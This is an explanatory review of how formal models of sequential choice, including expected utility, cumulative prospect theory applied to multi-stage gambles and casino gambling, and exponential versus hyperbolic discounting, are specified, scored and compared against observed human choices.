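# How well formal models of human sequential decision making capture observed choices

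## Multi-step choice problems and how a model of choice is tested

Sequential decision making means choosing in steps, where each choice affects which options come next and chance partly determines what happens in between. For example, a student picks a degree, learns a few years later whether she has passed, and then chooses between a job and further study. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists write formal models of such choices. A model uses a description of the problem (options, probabilities, payoffs, dates) to predict what a person will choose, or how likely they are to choose each option.

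Most of these models modify the same benchmark, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its stated probability and discount later outcomes at a constant rate. Cumulative prospect theory counts outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and transforms the probabilities. Models with present bias put extra weight on immediate outcomes. A newer family of models, from AI research, learns a reward function from which of two courses of action people say they prefer. Comparing the models requires an exact statement of the benchmark and a fair way to score a model against what people did. Both are easiest to see in a small example.

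### A gamble in two stages

The gamble ends at once with probability 0.75, and the person gets nothing. With probability 0.25, she chooses between 3,000 for sure and a lottery that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The gamble has five states: the start, the choice point, and three endings worth 0, 3,000 and 4,000. At the start the only action is to wait, which leads to the choice point with probability 0.25 and to the 0 ending with probability 0.75. At the choice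 point, the person can take the safe action, which always leads to the 3,000 ending, or the risky action, which leads to the 4,000 ending with probability 0.8 and to the 0 ending with probability 0.2. The reward is the utility of the money, received at the ending.

A policy is a rule that says what to choose in every state. Here only one state offers a choice, so there are two policies, "safe" and "risky", plus any rule that picks between them at random. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition in which the rule may also depend on the whole path so far. The wider definition matters for describing people because it covers someone who turns cautious at the choice point because she has just escaped a 75 percent chance of nothing.

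The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, which, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes, is close to what economists call present discounted value. The same policy can produce different returns, since chance intervenes, so the benchmark ranks policies by their expected return:

$$G=r_0+\beta r_1+\beta^2 r_2+\dots,\qquad V_\pi(s)=E\,[\,G \mid \text{start in } s \text{ and follow } \pi\,]$$

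Here $G$ is the return, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If the reward is utility, $V_\pi(s)$ is expected utility with a constant discount factor.

Finding the best policy is a matter of working from the end to the beginning, a procedure with the name backward induction. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, describe it in terms of certainty equivalents, a certainty equivalent being the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble. One replaces each lottery by its certainty equivalent, then each choice by its better option, and steps back. Take a person whose utility is proportional to money. The lottery is worth 3,200 to her, which beats 3,000, so the choice point is worth 3,200 and the whole gamble 800. For a person whose utility is the square root of money the lottery is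 worth only 2,560. She takes the 3,000, and would sell her place at the start of the gamble for 187.50. In larger problems a single equation, the Bellman equation, does the same work state by state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

### Why the plan and the later choice agree

Suppose the person has to commit herself before the first stage. The risky plan gives her 4,000 with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the safe plan gives her 3,000 with probability 0.25. Setting the utility of nothing at zero, she commits to the risky plan if

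$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000).$$

If she decides on arrival instead, she takes the risky option if

$$0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000).$$

The upper line is the lower one multiplied by 0.25, so the same option has the higher expected utility at both moments, whatever the shape of her utility curve.

This agreement rests on four assumptions. Independence, which concerns one-shot gambles, requires that a person who prefers P to Q still prefers P when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Here P is the sure 3,000, Q is the lottery, and each is mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing. Reduction of compound gambles lets her multiply probabilities across stages, so that she treats the risky plan as a 0.20 chance of 4,000. Dynamic consistency requires her to choose on arrival what she planned to choose, if nothing relevant has changed. The fourth assumption, called consequentialism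 or separability, requires her to ignore branches that can no longer occur and choose on arrival as she would if offered 3,000 or the lottery with no earlier stage. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, express this assumption as the maxim that bygones are bygones.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates a theorem that goes back to Peter Hammond and connects the four conditions. A person with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who reduces compound gambles and ignores dead branches is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence. In the gamble, ignoring dead branches makes her choice on arrival match her one-shot choice between 3,000 and the lottery. Reduction makes her plan match her one-shot choice between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000. Her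 plan and her choice on arrival therefore agree exactly when the two one-shot choices agree, as independence requires.

This result has practical importance because many people violate independence. They take the sure 3,000 over the lottery but prefer a 0.20 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, call this effect a well-attested violation of expected utility. A person with these preferences must also violate one of the other three assumptions, but the theorem doesn't identify which. She may abandon her plan when she reaches the later choice, she may stick to it because the risk she has already run still affects her preferences, or she may never have multiplied the probabilities. So a violation of independence in one-shot gambles does not, on its own, show that people break their plans.

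Testing dynamic consistency also poses a practical problem because researchers can't observe people's plans directly. Etchart-Vincent therefore compares two versions of the problem with the same order of events. People commit to their choices before any uncertainty resolves in one version and decide as they go in the other. If the choices differ, dynamic consistency fails.

So far the gamble has paid out only at the end, and time has meant only the order of events. When payoffs arrive at different dates, a constant discount factor $\beta$ keeps the plan consistent with the later choice, as independence does for risk. Suppose the choice comes next year, the safe option pays as soon as it is chosen, and the risky one pays a year after that. Today the comparison is between $0.25\beta\,u(3000)$ and $0.20\beta^2u(4000)$. At the choice point it is between $u(3000)$ and $0.80\beta\,u(4000)$. The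 first pair is again a multiple of the second, this time by $0.25\beta$, so the recommendation is the same. This is because each further year of delay reduces value by the same proportion, whenever that year falls.

### From a recommendation to a prediction

Expected utility as described so far names one best option. People who face the same problem twice do not always choose the same way, and a model that gives zero probability to something a person then does is simply refuted. Modellers therefore add a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the logit choice rule:

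$$P(\text{risky})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,(V_{\text{risky}}-V_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how sharply choice responds to value. At zero, the person picks either option with equal probability; when it is large, she picks the better option almost every time. Rawat and Rust show that researchers in econometrics and machine learning arrived at this formula separately. In the econometric interpretation, the person always takes her best option, but her behaviour looks random because she knows things about her situation that the observer does not. The randomness can also be interpreted as error, and the formula is the same.

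Under this rule, a person's choices in the two-stage gamble can change with timing even when her preferences do not. If the person with square-root utility has a $\lambda$ of 0.5, she takes the risky option with probability 0.11 on arrival but 0.37 when committing in advance, because the first stage shrinks the difference in value to a quarter of its size. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports the same argument, from the economist Graham Loomes, for one-shot gambles: random errors are more likely between scaled-down lotteries because their expected utilities are close together. Noise alone can never push one person's probability of choosing the option with lower expected utility past one half, but it can flip the majority in a mixed group. If 40 percent of people always choose the risky option and the rest behave like the person just described, the risky share is about 47 percent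 on arrival and 62 percent in advance, even though everyone is an expected utility maximiser with some noise.

### Scoring a model

Once a model gives probabilities, one can score it by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that it gave to the choices people made:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat p_i$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the option the person took in choice $i$. A lower score is better. A model that guesses between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ whatever people choose. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging.

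The loss usually cannot reach zero. If 80 percent of people take the safe option and the model has no information about individuals, its best prediction is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.50. Raw losses are therefore hard to interpret on their own. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes judging a model by how close it comes to the best achievable loss, estimated with a lookup table of the observed behaviour in each problem. If guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and the best achievable loss is 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.55 achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing. Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, and *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses a stricter one for risky and intertemporal choices, a constant prediction equal to the average choice rate over all the problems.

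A model with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any set of choices, including their random variation. Researchers therefore usually fit the parameters on some choices and compute the loss on others. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, in which entrants received the choice probabilities for 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict those for a held-out set. The difficulty of such a test depends on what is held out, because predicting a person's next answer to a familiar question is easier than predicting answers to a new question or the answers of a new person.

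When data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, researchers instead add a penalty for each parameter, commonly using the Akaike or the Bayesian information criterion. With 200 choices, an extra parameter improves the Akaike score only if it lowers the average loss by more than about 0.005. For the Bayesian score, the threshold is about 0.013. Both criteria are rough because they penalize all parameters equally, even though one parameter can add far more flexibility than another.

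A good score also does not show that the fitted parameters are meaningful. Researchers can check this by simulating choices from the model with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated data and seeing whether they recover the known values. In the two-stage gamble they would not. With money measured in thousands, a person with linear utility and a $\lambda$ of 5 takes the risky option with probability 0.73 on arrival and 0.56 in advance, and so does a person with utility $x^{0.9}$ and a $\lambda$ of about 10.2. No number of further answers to these two questions would tell them apart. The curvature of utility and the sharpness of choice are therefore not separately identifiable from this gamble, and estimating both requires other amounts or other odds. Rawat and Rust treat the general difficulty, that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, as a basic problem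 for both fields they survey.

### What it means to capture a choice

The claim that a model "captures" human choices can mean that it fits choices already on record, that it predicts new choices in the same kind of problem, or that it predicts choices after the problem has changed. For example, the chance of getting through the first stage might rise from 0.25 to 0.9, or a third stage might be added.

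A model that does well on one kind of test may do badly on the next. In the extreme case, a lookup table with enough data predicts new answers to old questions as well as any model can, but it has no entry for a new question. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* conjectures that economic models that predict less accurately than machine learning within one domain may transfer better to others. However, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that an economic model that does well on lotteries with two outcomes may do worse on lotteries with more.

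People often want a model so that they can predict choices in a changed problem. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data offer little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the existing tax, then used them to compute what owners would choose at other rates. These predictions are reliable only if preferences stay the same when the problem changes.

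### Choosing and judging

The model families also use different data. Models of risk and models of time mostly rely on choices people make while acting, when they know the odds but not the outcome. Collecting such data can require many participants. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer ran a real-money gamble with the same structure, offering £8 for sure against a 0.8 chance of £14. They gave each person only one paid task, because paying for one randomly drawn task out of several would have added a stage to the problem. Of the 329 people who had to survive an initial risk, 96 reached the choice.

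Researchers learn reward functions mostly from people's judgements between completed courses of action. In the gamble, a researcher might show someone a record in which a player chose the lottery and won 4,000 and another in which a player took the 3,000, and ask which is better. Many people would presumably pick the record with 4,000, even if they would have taken the 3,000 themselves. If the lottery had paid nothing, they would presumably pick the other record. The person judging knows the result of the lottery, which a player doesn't know when choosing. Researchers can apply the logit rule to both judgements and choices, but the values that go into it may differ.

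## Utility and probability weighting applied to a sequence of risky choices

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built cumulative prospect theory for single gambles. It values outcomes relative to a reference point and uses decision weights in place of probabilities. There is good reason to extend it to several steps, because Hammond's theorem implies that anyone who violates independence must depart from the benchmark somewhere in a multi-step problem, and cumulative prospect theory describes the violations precisely enough to compute where. The extension needs no new parameters, but it does need a rule for applying the weights across stages, and most of the trouble comes from the choice of that rule.

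### The value curve and the weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give an outcome $x$, counted from the reference point, the value

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\ell\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of additional money diminishes. At their estimate of 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84. The same exponent applies to losses, so losing a second hundred hurts a little less than losing the first, which makes people more willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. The coefficient $\ell$ measures loss aversion. Their estimate of 2.25 means a loss counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain.

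The weighting function is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. As $\gamma$ falls below 1, the curve becomes steeper near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman estimate 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives two slightly different curves, $w^+$ and $w^-$. A 1 percent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.055, and a 50 percent chance has a weight of 0.42.

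With several outcomes, one can't simply weight each probability on its own. A 5 percent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.132 and a 10 percent chance has 0.186. A person who weighted separately would therefore prefer a 5 percent chance of 100 plus a 5 percent chance of 99 to a 10 percent chance of 100, although the first lottery is never better and sometimes worse. Cumulative prospect theory avoids this by applying the curve to the chance of doing at least so well. For gains ranked from the smallest, $x_1$, to the largest, $x_n$, the decision weight of $x_i$ is

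$$\omega_i=w^+(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w^+(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n)$$

For losses, the ranking starts from the worst. The value of the gamble is the sum of $\omega_i\,v(x_i)$. In a lottery that pays 4,000 with probability 0.20, 3,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, the 4,000 has a weight of 0.261 and the 3,000 only 0.030. If the 5 percent chance belonged to the best prize instead, its weight would be 0.132. The weight of an unlikely outcome therefore depends on its rank, and is greatest when the outcome is the best or worst.

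The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and series of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 percent chance at $78. Twenty-two of the 25 showed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, taking risks when gains were unlikely or losses likely, and avoiding risks when gains were likely or losses unlikely. The parameters are medians of individual fits and describe even these students only approximately. For example, they imply that someone would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if it came with an even chance of winning about $274, whereas the students' median answer was $202.

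### The reversal in the two-stage gamble

In the gamble from the previous section, a person survives the first stage with probability 0.25 and then chooses between 3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. With an exponent of 0.88, the value of 4,000 is 1.288 times the value of 3,000. The weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80 are 0.261, 0.291 and 0.607. If she judges the whole plan and counts the value of 3,000 as 1, she compares

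$$0.261\times1.288=0.336 \quad\text{with}\quad 0.291,$$

and plans to take the lottery. If she judges only the last stage, she compares

$$0.607\times1.288=0.782 \quad\text{with}\quad 1,$$

and takes the 3,000.

The reversal does not depend on the exact shape of the value curve. An expected utility maximiser compares $u(3000)/u(4000)$ with 0.80 both when planning and at the last stage. With decision weights, the threshold is 0.90 for the plan and 0.61 for the last stage, so anyone whose ratio lies between these thresholds reverses their choice. For a power function, this happens with exponents from about 0.38 to 1.73.

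Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, presented these choices to students and university faculty as hypothetical questions, with amounts in Israeli pounds. The median family's net income was then about 3,000 pounds a month. Of 95 people, 80 percent preferred a sure 3,000 to a 0.80 chance of 4,000, but 65 percent preferred a 0.20 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. More than half gave answers that conflict under expected utility theory. Random error around expected utility doesn't easily explain this. If a person's errors on the two questions are independent and she picks the better option on each at least half the time, her answers will conflict at most half the time. A sample of 95 could exceed that limit by chance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

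The flip also occurs when neither option is certain. Of 66 people, 86 percent preferred a 0.90 chance of 3,000 to a 0.45 chance of 6,000, while 73 percent preferred a 0.001 chance of 6,000 to a 0.002 chance of 3,000. With the 1992 median parameters, the model narrowly mispredicts the first choice, giving values of 0.727 for the 6,000 gamble and 0.712 for the 3,000 gamble. An exponent of 0.8 would correct this.

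Unlike the evidence so far, Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage problem suggests that people do not weight the whole plan. They described it to 141 people, who had to choose before the first stage began. The final probabilities were again 0.25 for the 3,000 and 0.20 for the lottery, so people who weight the whole plan should have chosen the lottery. But 78 percent chose the 3,000, almost the same share as when there was no first stage. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people ignore whatever the options have in common, here the 75 percent chance of getting nothing, and compare what remains.

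Participants in this experiment chose in advance, so the results can't show whether people break their plans. The choices violated the reduction of compound gambles, because people did not treat the risky plan as a 0.20 chance of 4,000. This is a problem for applying the weighting curve to a plan's overall odds.

### Weighting the final outcomes once, or weighting at every stage

There are two ways to extend the theory, and Brihaye and colleagues contrast them in their review of earlier work. The first is to compute the distribution of final outcomes that each policy leads to and apply the weights once, to that distribution. The other, "nested" way is to apply the weights at every transition. For a problem that pays only at the end, this amounts to a Bellman equation with decision weights in place of probabilities:

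$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\omega(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

In the gamble, nested weighting gives the 4,000 a weight of 0.291 × 0.607 = 0.177 instead of 0.261. The first-stage factor of 0.291 multiplies both options, so it does not affect which one ranks higher. A person who weights this way plans to take the 3,000, which most of the 141 respondents chose. In this problem she also follows her plan, even though she violates independence.

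A drawback is that the number of stages now affects the value of a gamble, even when the overall chance of winning is the same. A single draw with a 0.25 chance of winning has a weight of 0.291. If winning instead requires two heads in a row, each head has a weight of 0.42, so the combined weight is 0.42 squared, or about 0.18. Splitting the draw into two stages therefore reduces the prize's value by more than a third. This may be true of people, but it is a strong prediction, and it becomes stronger with every stage that a modeller adds to the description of the problem.

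Weighting once avoids this but produces the reversal, so the model needs a further assumption about how people handle a plan they will later want to break. A naive person doesn't foresee the change in preference, a sophisticated person foresees it and plans around it, and a resolute person keeps to the first plan regardless.

Suppose someone offers the person a sure 800 not to play. At the 1992 estimates, the risky plan is worth a sure 868 to her at the start and the safe plan a sure 737. If she is naive, she turns down the 800 because she intends to follow the risky plan. On arrival, she finds the lottery worth only 2,270 and takes the 3,000, so she has given up 800 for a course of action she valued at 737. A sophisticated person knows she would take the 3,000, so she accepts the 800. A resolute person declines the 800 and takes the lottery on arrival, even though she would then prefer the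 3,000. Someone with nested weights accepts the 800, like the sophisticated person. The sophisticated person would pay for a way to commit to the risky plan, since it raises the value of the game from 737 to 868, but the person with nested weights has no use for one.

Either extension also needs a rule for where the reference point is after the first stage. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000, then offered them either 500 more for sure or an even chance of 1,000 more. Of these people, 84 percent took the sure amount. Another 68 people were told to imagine having received 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69 percent gambled. The final amounts are identical in both versions, so people apparently measured gains and losses from their position after the bonus.

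If a player who survives the first stage of the gamble also starts to see the 3,000 as hers, the lottery becomes a 0.8 chance of gaining 1,000 and a 0.2 chance of losing 3,000, and she rejects it by a much wider margin. The theory has no rule for when this shift occurs, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing exists. In a long sequence, a modeller can change the predictions a great deal by moving the reference point.

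### A gambler who plans to leave after losing

In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2012) applies probability weighting to a gambler's whole plan. The casino offers a series of fair bets, such as even chances of winning or losing 10. Loss aversion makes any one of these bets unattractive by itself. However, a plan about when to stop can turn the series into something like a lottery ticket, with a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain, which probability weighting makes attractive.

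A three-bet version can be worked through by hand. Suppose a gambler has an exponent of 0.95, a loss aversion of 1.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for both gains and losses, and her reference point is the money she came in with. If she doesn't randomize her decisions, her best plan is to bet until her first loss. This plan is worth +0.13 to her, on a scale where winning 10 is worth 1, so she enters.

Suppose she wins the first bet. Leaving with 10 is now worth 1, and her best plan for continuing is worth 0.85, so she leaves. At the start, three wins in a row had a probability of 1/8 and a weight of 0.21, 1.7 times the probability. After one win, the remaining two wins have a probability of 1/4 and a weight of 0.27, hardly more than the probability. She no longer overweights her chance of the big prize by much, and she would be risking a sure gain to get it.

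If she loses the first bet, leaving is worth −1.5 and her best plan for continuing is worth −0.92, so she stays. The new plan is to bet a third time if she gets back to even and to leave if she falls to −20. She breaks that plan too. Back at even she leaves, and at −20 she bets again. What she does is the mirror image of what she planned:

| Final result | Probability under the plan | Probability under her actual behaviour |
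|---|---|---|
| +30 | 1/8 | 0 |
| +10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −10 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −30 | 0 | 1/8 |

At the door she would have valued the right-hand column at −0.64 and gone home. A sophisticated gambler goes home unless she can commit to the plan, for example by leaving her bank card behind.

Barberis computed the value of every strategy in a casino with five bets, for more than 8,000 combinations of parameters, and found the same pattern. *Until the Bitter End*, by Ebert and Strack, summarizes these results as showing that naive gamblers typically plan to stop when they lose and continue when they win, but then do the opposite. Barberis notes that the tree of wins and losses could also represent a stock price. Naive investors would then sell their winners and hold their losers, as individual investors do in practice, despite intending the reverse. One set of curves, estimated from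 single gambles, thus accounts for why people enter the casino, what they plan to do there and how they depart from that plan, which is probably the best argument for applying the theory to sequences.

The pattern depends on the parameters. With the 1992 medians, the gambler would decline the three bets because her loss aversion is too strong. To accept, she would need more rounds, which allow longer odds.

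### A gambler who never leaves

Ebert and Strack ask what happens when the odds can be as long as the gambler likes, and their answer is that if she is naive she never stops. The argument starts with a single bet. At the 1992 medians, a 1 percent chance of winning 99 against a 99 percent chance of losing 1 has a positive value, although it is exactly fair: the gain contributes 3.15 and the loss takes away 2.13. Ebert and Strack prove that such a bet exists at every level of wealth and can be arbitrarily small, provided that some probability $p$ satisfies

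$$w^+(p)>\frac{\ell p}{1-p+\ell p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w^-(1-p)<\frac{1-p}{1-p+\ell p}$$

and that the value function has no infinitely sharp kink. In words, she has to overweight the unlikely gain and underweight the likely loss by enough to outweigh her loss aversion. The usual weighting functions satisfy this at all parameter values. Since the bet is strictly attractive, a slightly unfair version of it is attractive too.

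If her wealth moves continuously, like a share price, she can construct the bet herself by planning to stop once she has lost 1 more or gained 99. She prefers this plan to stopping now. If she loses the 1, she finds a new plan of the same kind and again prefers it to stopping. This continues whatever her history and reference point, even if the game is heavily unfavourable. In a casino where she loses on average, she plays until she is bankrupt. She never exercises an option, even one she could exercise at a profit today. She also never sells a share, so the model no longer predicts the tendency to sell winners, which had seemed to support it.

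Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility immediately quits any game with fair or unfavourable odds. Ebert and Strack show that even a very risk-loving maximiser quits if the expected loss is large enough and the outcomes vary little enough.

Barberis's gamblers do stop, because fair coin flips produce long odds only in combination, and near the end of the five rounds too few flips remain for a skewed plan. Ebert and Strack replace the coin flips with bets on a single number in French roulette and find that a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters then never stops, regardless of the number of rounds. They also note that the theorem does not cover some settings, such as blackjack at $10,000 a hand or large indivisible investments.

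One could instead assume that people are sophisticated or committed to a plan, rather than naive. Such people can stop, but they also never break a plan in the way that made the casino model plausible. One could also drop the weighting curve and keep only the value function, which, as Ebert and Strack point out, gives reasonable predictions about when investors sell. Without the curve, however, the model doesn't explain the two-stage gamble.

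Another reply is that the weighting curve is unreliable for tiny probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman regard their formula as a reasonable approximation only between 5 and 95 percent, and note that people sometimes ignore very small chances altogether. This may explain why a gambler would not enter a casino, but it does little to explain why she would leave once she had started. At her reference point, with the 1992 value function, a fair bet attracts her only if her chance of winning is below about 4 percent, which is outside the formula's reliable range. Once she is ahead or behind, a small bet no longer crosses the reference point, so loss aversion plays no part. Any fair bet with a winning chance of up to about a third then attracts her if it is small enough.

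Questioning whether people construct these plans at all seems more promising. The theorem assumes that people work out the overall odds of a long plan and weight them as one lottery, but most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did not do this even when the gamble had only two stages.

### Coins, memory and the cost of computing a plan

Under cumulative prospect theory with weights on the final outcomes, randomising between two policies can be better than following either one, which is never the case under expected utility. For example, a bet with a 10 percent chance of winning 110 and a 90 percent chance of losing 10 has a value of −1.6 at the 1992 median parameters, so a person would rather do nothing. If she instead tosses a coin and takes the bet only on heads, her chance of winning falls to 5 percent and her chance of losing falls to 45 percent. The weight on winning falls by 29 percent,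 from 0.186 to 0.132, while the weight on losing falls by 45 percent, from 0.775 to 0.423. This plan has a value of +1.0, so she prefers it to doing nothing. However, she must be able to commit to it, because when the coin lands heads she faces the bet that she rejected.

A gambler can decide whether to leave the casino based on her past outcomes instead of a coin toss. For example, if she is even after four bets, she might leave if she won the first and stay if she lost it. Her choice would look random to someone who knew only the number of bets and her current winnings. He, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model*, show that path-dependent and randomized strategies strictly improve on those that Barberis computed, which depended only on the time and the gambler's current winnings.

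Brihaye and colleagues study a broad class of Markov decision processes in which the payoff depends on the first target state that the person reaches. They show that the best policy may have to randomise, but it can always base its choices on the current state alone. If payments accumulate along the way, the state would have to include the running total.

Finding the policy with the highest value under cumulative prospect theory is harder than under expected utility. The Bellman equation no longer applies, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all the outcomes of the policy, including those on branches that the person will never reach. Brihaye and colleagues instead work out which combinations of outcome probabilities a policy can produce and search among them for the one with the highest value, though the search can have many local peaks. Their algorithm approximates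 the value to any chosen precision, in time that may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that a single parameter accounts for the growth beyond polynomial time. When the problem involves only chance and no choices, the time is polynomial. The casino problem has enough structure to be easier, and *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* reduces it to a tractable mathematical program for a gambler who faces a deadline and may randomise, whether she is naive or committed.

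An exponential bound for the general problem does not refute the model, because people may behave roughly as if they had solved the problem without doing the computation. But it does make the whole-plan version less plausible as an account of how people think in a long sequence. Nested weighting is more plausible in this respect, since a person can work backwards one stage at a time.

### Support from single gambles

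All of this assumes that the theory is right about single gambles. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, argue that the evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between pairs of lotteries and paid out one choice at random. Net prizes reached $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students. In 32 of the pairs, the students received an endowment, and some or all of the outcomes were framed as losses from it. Harrison and Swarthout estimated the full model, with every parameter free, and its rivals.

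Most students behaved as if they subtracted the loss from the endowment and judged what they would take home, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's respondents left their imaginary bonuses out of the calculation. The best single description of the students' choices was rank-dependent utility, which includes probability weighting but no reference point or loss aversion. Harrison and Swarthout could classify almost all the students as following either rank-dependent utility or expected utility, and a majority followed rank-dependent utility.

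One can object that the students were gambling with the experimenters' money. Paying for one choice out of a hundred also adds the stage that Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer avoided, and Harrison and Swarthout acknowledge that this procedure is less harmless than some claim. Their data are still considerably better than data from 25 students paid a flat fee.

The criticism affects some predictions more than others. The reversal in the two-stage gamble involves only gains, so a person with rank-dependent utility and the same curves reverses in the same way. But suppose the gambler in the three-bet casino example keeps her weighting curve and values money linearly, with no reference point. She still enters, planning to leave if she loses the first bet and to play all three if she wins it. After one bet, she faces the same problem whether she has won or lost, and she leaves in both cases. She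 still breaks her plan after a win, but she no longer chases losses, because loss chasing comes from the reference point, the part of the theory least supported by the choices of Harrison and Swarthout's students.

The numerical estimates also transfer less well than their wide use suggests. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory’s Functional Menagerie*, Stott combined different value functions, weighting functions and choice rules into 256 versions of the model and fitted them to people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles. The best version used a power value function, the logit rule and Drazen Prelec's weighting curve rather than the 1992 formula. Which curve fitted best depended on the other two components, so a parameter estimated in one version may not mean the same thing in another. This matters little for the two-stage gamble, where a wide range of values gives the reversal, but a moderate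 change in loss aversion decides whether the casino gambler goes in at all. Casino gamblers also stake their own money. Harrison and Swarthout found more support for the full theory when students had earned the endowment that covered their losses, but rank-dependent utility still described their choices best.

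## Discount functions and choices spread over time

The casino gambler abandons her plan because the odds ahead of her have changed. People may also abandon a plan when no odds have changed and a date has simply come closer. To describe this, economists and psychologists replace the benchmark's constant discount factor with a discount function $D(t)$, the weight that an outcome $t$ periods away has today. The usual forms are

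$$\text{exponential: } D(t)=\delta^t\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } D(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}\qquad \text{quasi-hyperbolic: } D(0)=1,\; D(t)=\beta\delta^t \text{ for } t\ge 1$$

The notation differs from that of the Bellman equation. Here $\delta$ is the constant discount factor, and $\beta$ measures present bias. There is no present bias when $\beta=1$, and a lower $\beta$ gives less weight to everything after the present.

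O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate the difference with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect virtually everyone to prefer April 1 when asked in February, and most people to put the work off when April 1 arrives. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\delta=1$, a person in February compares 5.6 discounted hours with 6.4 and plans to work on April 1. On that day she compares 7 with 6.4 and postpones. A hyperbolic discounter with $k=0.02$ per day also switches, preferring April 1 by a narrow margin in February (3.21 against 3.25) and April 15 by a wider one when April 1 arrives (7 against 6.25). An exponential discounter ranks the options the same way both times, as in the two-stage gamble with dated payoffs.

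### Why only a constant rate preserves every plan

In 1955 Robert Strotz asked, in words that Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, quote, whether someone free to reconsider a plan will "abide by it or disobey it". His answer depends on ratios. Today, a person who trades off dates $t$ and $t+s$ gives them the weights $D(t)$ and $D(t+s)$. When date $t$ comes, the weights are 1 and $D(s)$. She is sure to stand by every plan only if

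$$\frac{D(t+s)}{D(t)}=D(s)\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and } s.$$

Setting $s=1$ gives $D(2)=D(1)^2$, then $D(3)=D(1)^3$, and so on, which is exponential discounting with $\delta=D(1)$. A hyperbolic function does not satisfy the condition. With $k=1$, a one-period delay halves the value of something due now, but reduces the value of something due in ten periods by only a twelfth.

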